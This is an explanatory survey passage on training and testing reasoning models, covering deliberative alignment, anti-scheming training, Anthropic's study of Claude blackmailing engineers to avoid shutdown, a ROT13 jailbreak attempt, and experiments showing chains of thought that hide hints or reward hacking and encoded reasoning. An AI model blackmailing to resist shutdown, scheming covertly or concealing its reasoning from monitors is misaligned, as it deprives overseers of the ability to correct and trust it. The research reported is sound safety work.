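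Training can prepare a model for such interruptions. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA cut chains at random points and kept the original final answers, to teach the model to answer from an unfinished chain. Because the answer in these examples depends on work that is no longer in the text, the model has to finish that work internally or guess. Qwen3 can also answer from an interrupted chain, though Alibaba reports that it was not specifically trained to do so.

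Ideally, the model or a program in front of it would choose the right effort for each question. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5's Auto mode. Raschka thinks it was "probably more miss than hit" and could no longer find it in the interface by July 2026.

### Chains that consult written rules

Effort settings control how much a model writes but not what it writes about. Prompting a model for a particular kind of chain is unreliable. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models rarely follow instructions about how to write their chains, even though they follow similar instructions in their answers. Training examples affect the content of chains more than prompts do.

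OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models to consider safety rules before answering. Earlier methods used such rules only to label or score responses, which left the model to infer the rules from many examples. In the new method, the rules appear in the chain:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt, along with a request that they bear on, and have a reasoning model write a chain and a response.
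3. Keep the examples that a reward model with access to the rules scores highly, and delete the rules from their prompts.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores the responses.

The model does most of its learning in the third step. In the training data, the chain refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model can predict the chain only by learning the rules and when they apply. Nobody has to write chains or answers by hand.

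OpenAI shows one of o1's chains of thought, responding to a request that a user encoded in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user asked for a reply that doesn't reveal the decoded text. The model decodes the request and finds a question about taking payments for a pornographic website in a way the police can't trace. It considers its policy on helping people break the law, concludes that the user chose the cipher to get around the policy, and refuses.

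According to OpenAI, o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. Since o1 also reasons better in general, this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the rules. OpenAI also reports that the training generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations.

Three months earlier, OpenAI had argued that it couldn't train o1's chain of thought to comply with its policies if the chain was to stay useful for monitoring. The method is in tension with that argument because it fine-tunes the model on chains selected for how well they handle those policies.

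The most demanding test of the method concerns covert behaviour, such as lying, falsifying work or hiding a broken rule. According to a summary by the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes training o3 and o4-mini on rules against such behaviour and testing them in 26 kinds of situation unlike the training tasks. Covert behaviour fell sharply, probably in part because the models recognised that they were being tested, but it didn't disappear. Hidden goals could remain after the training, and later training for other abilities removed some of the benefit.

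The rules don't always carry over to other models or languages. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that weaker models fine-tuned on stronger models' chains about safety rules remained less safe than their teachers, and traces some of their unsafe responses to their base models. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Making that model safe in other languages required translating the chains in the training data as well as the users' requests.

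The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *On Deliberative Alignment*, that the method protects only against what the written rules cover. A model that has learned to look up the relevant rule has less guidance when no rule applies.

### Examples that explain the choice

Anthropic has tested whether training a model to explain its choices carries over to situations the examples don't resemble. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a known failure of Claude 4. In a fictional scenario, the model had a goal, learned that engineers were about to shut it down, and sometimes blackmailed one of them to prevent it. Across this scenario and two others, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs.

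They first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas, had Claude respond to them, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. They then repeated the process with an extra instruction in the prompt to be open, respect rules and think carefully about the role of AI, and deleted the instruction before training. OpenAI used the same method with its safety rules. The model behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations before acting.

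The last row of the table comes from a different kind of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The model only has to give a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
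| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with better reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of dilemmas with about a 28th as much text, although it contained no blackmail scenarios and the model never had to act on its own. Claude drafted each response, then reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so giving advice wasn't enough unless the responses were also of high quality.

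In this study, "reasoning" means the explanation in the model's visible response. Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, Claude's separate chain of thought, in all of these training sets. Still, they quote one response from after the advice training that looks much like a chain of thought. Told to expect a shutdown, the model goes through five options, rejects blackmail as a misuse of private information, and decides to comply because the company's leaders approved the shutdown through a proper process.

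The three scenarios can't show whether a model has become safer in general, especially when its training data resembles them. So the researchers also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best, ahead of the models trained on either set of dilemmas. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas. Those two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audit.

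It's less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. The extra instruction could have made the responses more cautious or more deferential, and the rewriting step could have improved them in several ways at once. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their findings. They tested mostly mid-sized and small Claude models, and they don't expect this training to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards if reinforcement learning encourages it to.

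Developers can also put reasons into documents that the model trains on before it learns to hold a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which explain why the characters act as they do. With enough of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though few of them were about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the model kept improving.

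In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that such documents also change what a model learns from examples. They first trained models on texts discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier texts described.

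## Testing whether the trained reasoning holds up

A model that has learned to reason in steps can fail in two ways that an ordinary test score doesn't reveal. It may solve only problems that resemble its training examples, or its chains of thought may leave out what determined the answer. These need separate tests because either failure can occur without the other. A model can solve a new kind of problem without mentioning that it found the answer in the prompt, or get a new problem wrong and still accurately describe how it reached its answer.

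### New combinations of familiar steps

Researchers can tell whether a problem is unlike the training examples only if they know what those examples were. For this reason, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. Each question gives a short string of letters and names two operations to apply in order. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying them to APPLE in that order gives NCCYR, which is the chain of thought, and then CCYRN, which is the answer.

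The models got every chain and answer right for combinations of operations they had trained on. When one of the four possible combinations was missing from the training data, they got it right 0.01% of the time, even though they had trained on both operations. If the missing combination was the alphabet operation twice, they wrote the correct first step and then applied the other operation, as in a combination they had trained on. For APPLE, they would write NCCYR and then CCYRN, when the correct answer is APPLE.

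In another test, models trained to apply the two operations in one order had to apply them in the reverse order. Every answer was right even though every chain was wrong, because the order doesn't affect the result. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, but the middle string should now be PPLEA. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the models may have applied the operations in the wrong order and recorded that accurately, in which case the chains were incorrect but faithful.

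Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the length used in training. Models trained only on one-operation problems couldn't solve two-operation problems. Stray tokens in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when they appeared among the letters or the names of the operations. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

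Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also prove a bound on how badly a model can do there:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R_test is the expected loss on test problems, R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 to 1. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. It is an upper limit, so it can't show that a model has to fail. If the test problems never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, although the loss can't exceed B. The theorem therefore gives no information about combinations missing from training, and all the evidence about them is experimental.

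The experiments are convincing for these models, but the training data had very little variety. With two operations and three combinations, a model can do perfectly in training by learning three separate procedures, so training doesn't require it to learn the operations as parts it can recombine. The models also quickly learned to handle the missing kind of example when it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of fine-tuning.

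### Varied problems and long proofs

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, varied the training problems on a much larger scale. They generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which uses connectives such as "and", "or" and "if". A model has to decide whether each statement is true. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on a proof followed by the verdict, and another copy on the verdict alone. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements needed longer ones.

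The statements came in four collections. Two contained a wide variety of statements, most with fairly short proofs. The other two were narrow. One amounts to checking whether an item appears in a list, and the other contains versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two), whose proofs can be extremely long.

Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the broad collections, especially when the models were large, but models that answered directly did better on the narrow ones. The largest gap in favor of answering directly was 50 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole statements. The pattern was the same for the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

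This is surprising, because a chain of reasoning should help most on long step-by-step problems. It happened in large part because the models often failed to finish. Those that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary mistakes, such as calling a false statement true, but on the deepest problems many of their responses never reached a verdict. The distilled models trained for only one pass had the same trouble. Models that answer directly avoid this problem, and in a narrow set of problems with only two possible answers, they may also find regularities that predict the verdict without proving anything.

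Tong and colleagues found the same reversal in a simpler task, where a small network decides whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate lines. With more lines, direct answers generalised worse to greater distances, while answers given after a chain of reasoning stayed accurate. With longer lines, direct answers did better. Doubling the network's width doubled the length of line it could handle when answering directly, but increased it only about 1.4 times when it wrote a chain. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, attributes this to dilution, meaning that the few tokens that matter are harder to pick out in a long chain.

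These models learned from fixed, correct proofs, without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would directly discourage unfinished responses, because they earn no reward for a correct answer. The result is therefore a reason for caution about training models to copy long worked examples, but it may not apply to models such as o1. Models trained on a wide variety of statements did use their written steps to solve longer problems, which also puts the missing combinations in context.

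### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

The best-known test of commercial reasoning models on longer problems came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

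The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better, even when both could use the same total number of tokens. On large puzzles, all of them scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

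Alex Lawsen replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without certain people meeting, and with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat this is impossible. The models had scored zero for failing to do it. Lawsen also argued that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than a model could write. The table uses the reply's estimate of 10 tokens per move and adds the chance of a flawless list if a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, an invented figure:

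| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

A list of moves for 13 disks doesn't fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. But most models failed before nine disks, which Lawsen concedes is well below the limit. He suggests that models stop before reaching it, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early explains why a list is unfinished, but not why it contains an illegal move.

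Apple's researchers revised their paper, dropping the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Their best evidence is the position of the first mistake, which typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that made mistakes at that rate on every puzzle would also make a mistake in about half of its 31-move solutions for five disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved those almost every time. So the models made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, and a small, constant error rate adding up over many moves can't be the whole explanation.

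In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew the procedure, though they may have remembered the program, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Writing the program is also a different task from carrying out thousands of moves without one.

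In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit argument by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

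On solvable River Crossing puzzles, though, the same model reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 moves. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats a short routine. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, so the number of moves alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

The Apple study found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but its title overstates the result. Carrying out a long procedure by hand without a mistake is one part of reasoning, and people are bad at it too. *LEAD* (2026), a later project on the same kind of puzzle, has a more informative design because it locates the mistakes. It supplies the strategy and requires the model to give both the move and the resulting position at every step. This makes it possible to distinguish choosing the wrong move from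 choosing the right move but carrying it out incorrectly.

### Long proofs in 2026

AI systems have since proved new results in mathematics, which counts against some readers' view that the puzzle results showed a permanent limit on reasoning models. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about the prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts worked through that proof.

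A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. None of these problems had a known solution for a model to copy, so a model can do more than repeat solutions from its training data.

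However, these proofs and the puzzle failures measure different things, much as pass@k and pass@1 do. Finding a proof takes only one successful attempt, however many fail, and a checker can reject a wrong step before anything else depends on it. The Hanoi test allowed one attempt without tools and counted a single illegal move as failure.

Current models still lose accuracy as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which each event must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's coding tool, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step scenes as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around the model accounts for part of the drop.

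### Influences that the chain leaves out

The second question is how faithful a written chain of reasoning is, meaning how closely it reflects what determined the answer. To test this, researchers need to change something they know affects the answer and check whether the chain mentions it. Reading the chain alone isn't enough, because a convincing explanation may have had nothing to do with the answer.

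Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, reordering the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)" and leaving the new question unchanged. The models then chose "(A)" more often, and their chains of thought gave other reasons without mentioning the pattern. Since only the order of the options had changed, the pattern must have caused the shift. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this as evidence of a structural gap between the reasons a model gives and the factors that decide its answer.

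Those models wrote chains because of a prompt. In April 2025, Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or a block of made-up metadata that included an answer. Some hints were right and others wrong. When a model used the hint, they checked whether the chain mentioned it:

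| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Hints like "you have gained unauthorized access" | 41% | 19% |

Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

In a further experiment, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the test setups it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In an example about cancer risk, the model argued at length in its chain of thought that fish was the right answer, without mentioning the hint that pointed to it.

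### Newer measurements, and what counts as a mention

Young extended the hint test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. When a hint had changed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also much shorter than chains and omit most of their content.

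These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, partly because the judging differed. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%. For R1, the rate was 94.8% with the panel method and 74.8% with Claude. Anthropic's rate for R1 was 39%, but it also used different prompts and another version of the model.

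The disagreement was greatest when the hint was somebody's opinion. The panel method classified 97.3% of those chains as faithful, while Claude classified 53.9% as faithful. A chain might mention that the professor suggested B, but argue for B on other grounds without indicating that the suggestion affected the answer. The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude.

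A percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without the type of hint and the rule for counting. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Despite these differences, every model tested sometimes used a hint without acknowledging it.

A chain may not need to be completely faithful to be useful for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines how much a reader can learn from the chain about whether a model is misbehaving, and reports that reading chains can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. A chain can help reveal misbehavior even if it omits some influences on the model's answer. However, a chain that mentions every hint in a quiz can still omit a fact that a safety team needs.

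### Why rewarding answers doesn't make chains honest

A reward for the final answer can reinforce dishonest chains of thought as well as faulty ones. Suppose the prompt for a medical question includes the grading program's code, which shows that it accepts C. In one chain, the model mentions the code and answers C. In another, it invents a medical argument for C. Both chains earn a reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage even though only the first is honest.

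Filtering can increase a model's hidden use of the code without rewarding it for hiding anything. Suppose a model uses the code to reach the rewarded answer in 50 of 100 attempts, and mentions the code in five of those 50 chains. Fine-tuning on the successful chains produces a model that reaches the rewarded answer in nearly every attempt, but still mentions the code in about one chain in ten. Hidden use of the code has risen from 45 attempts in 100 to about 90. If chains that mention the code were penalised, training would also favour leaving it out.

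A model has less freedom to write reasoning it doesn't use when the problem is hard. If a calculation is too long to finish before the first token of the answer, as in the rotation task, the model has to write out the intermediate results. A hint removes the need for any calculation, so the model can write anything before the answer. The standard hint experiments therefore test chains of thought in cases where the model needs them least to reach the answer.

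Anthropic tried to use this by rewarding Claude for correct answers to difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to rely more on its chain and so report hints more often. The rate at which Claude reported hints at first rose by 63% on one test and 41% on the other, in relative terms. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training. But the researchers measured this rate on multiple-choice questions that Claude could answer without a chain, and they acknowledge that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid showing its reasoning.

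Even then, the chain has to include only the steps the calculation needs. It could contain every intermediate result and still omit why the model chose its method, or that it recognised the problem. The steps don't have to be readable either. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded reasoning in text that looked ordinary to human readers. The argument also depends on the network's design, because recurrent depth, which OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses, lets a model do more serial work before it writes anything.

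### Four checks a reader can run

The first check is to change a problem's details but keep its structure. For example, Roger could have stamps instead of tennis balls, with different numbers and the sentences in a different order. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was probably relying on the familiar wording or had memorised the problem. But new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and unusual notation can change how the text divides into tokens, so it's best to change one thing at a time. A stable score is weak evidence of general ability if the training text contained thousands of similar problems. A new exam is a stronger test, though exams differ in difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse, which suggests that some 2024 problems had leaked into training data.

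Lengthening the problem shows whether the model can keep a procedure going. Some drop in accuracy is normal, so the useful comparison is with what a constant error rate per step would give. At a constant rate, a model that solves 90% of 10-step problems gets each step right about 99% of the time, and should solve about 81% of 20-step problems and 66% of 40-step problems. If it solves only 20% of the 40-step problems, something besides accumulated error is going wrong. The cause may still be trivial, so it helps to read the failed responses to see whether the model made a wrong step, hit the length limit, or stopped with a remark that the pattern continues. It also helps to check that the longer problem has a solution.

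Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the chain by cutting the chain short or altering it, if the model allows prefilling. When a model multiplies 47 × 36, for example, they can change the line "47 × 6 = 282" to "47 × 6 = 292" and let it continue. If it answers 1,702, it used the written number. If it still answers 1,692, it may have ignored the chain, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without comment. If the chain is cut short instead, an unchanged answer could mean that the rest was unnecessary or that the remaining part already contained the answer. A worse answer could mean only that the model has never had to continue from such a fragment. In work that Young summarises, Lanham and colleagues cut and altered Claude's chains in these ways and found that the effect varied a great deal between tasks, so a result for arithmetic doesn't carry over to questions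 about law.

The last check is to plant a hint. A tester asks each question several times without the hint, then adds a remark that points to a wrong option and reads the reasoning chains of the answers that switch. If 30 answers out of 100 move to the hinted option, but six would have moved there anyway on a second try, the hint explains about 24 of them. If nine of the 30 chains mention the hint, the share that mention it is between 30% and 38%, depending on whether the six chance switches are counted. OpenAI's researchers faced the same problem of chance differences, and in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a method for filtering out cases where noise dominates.

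If a hint clearly changed the model's answer but the chain never mentions it, that is good evidence that the chain is incomplete. A chain that does mention the hint is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model may report an obvious hint but omit a subtle one, and the rest of the chain may still be inaccurate. If the hints change no answers, the test gives no information about faithfulness. Where a company shows users only a summary of the chain, the summary may have left out a hint that the full chain mentions.
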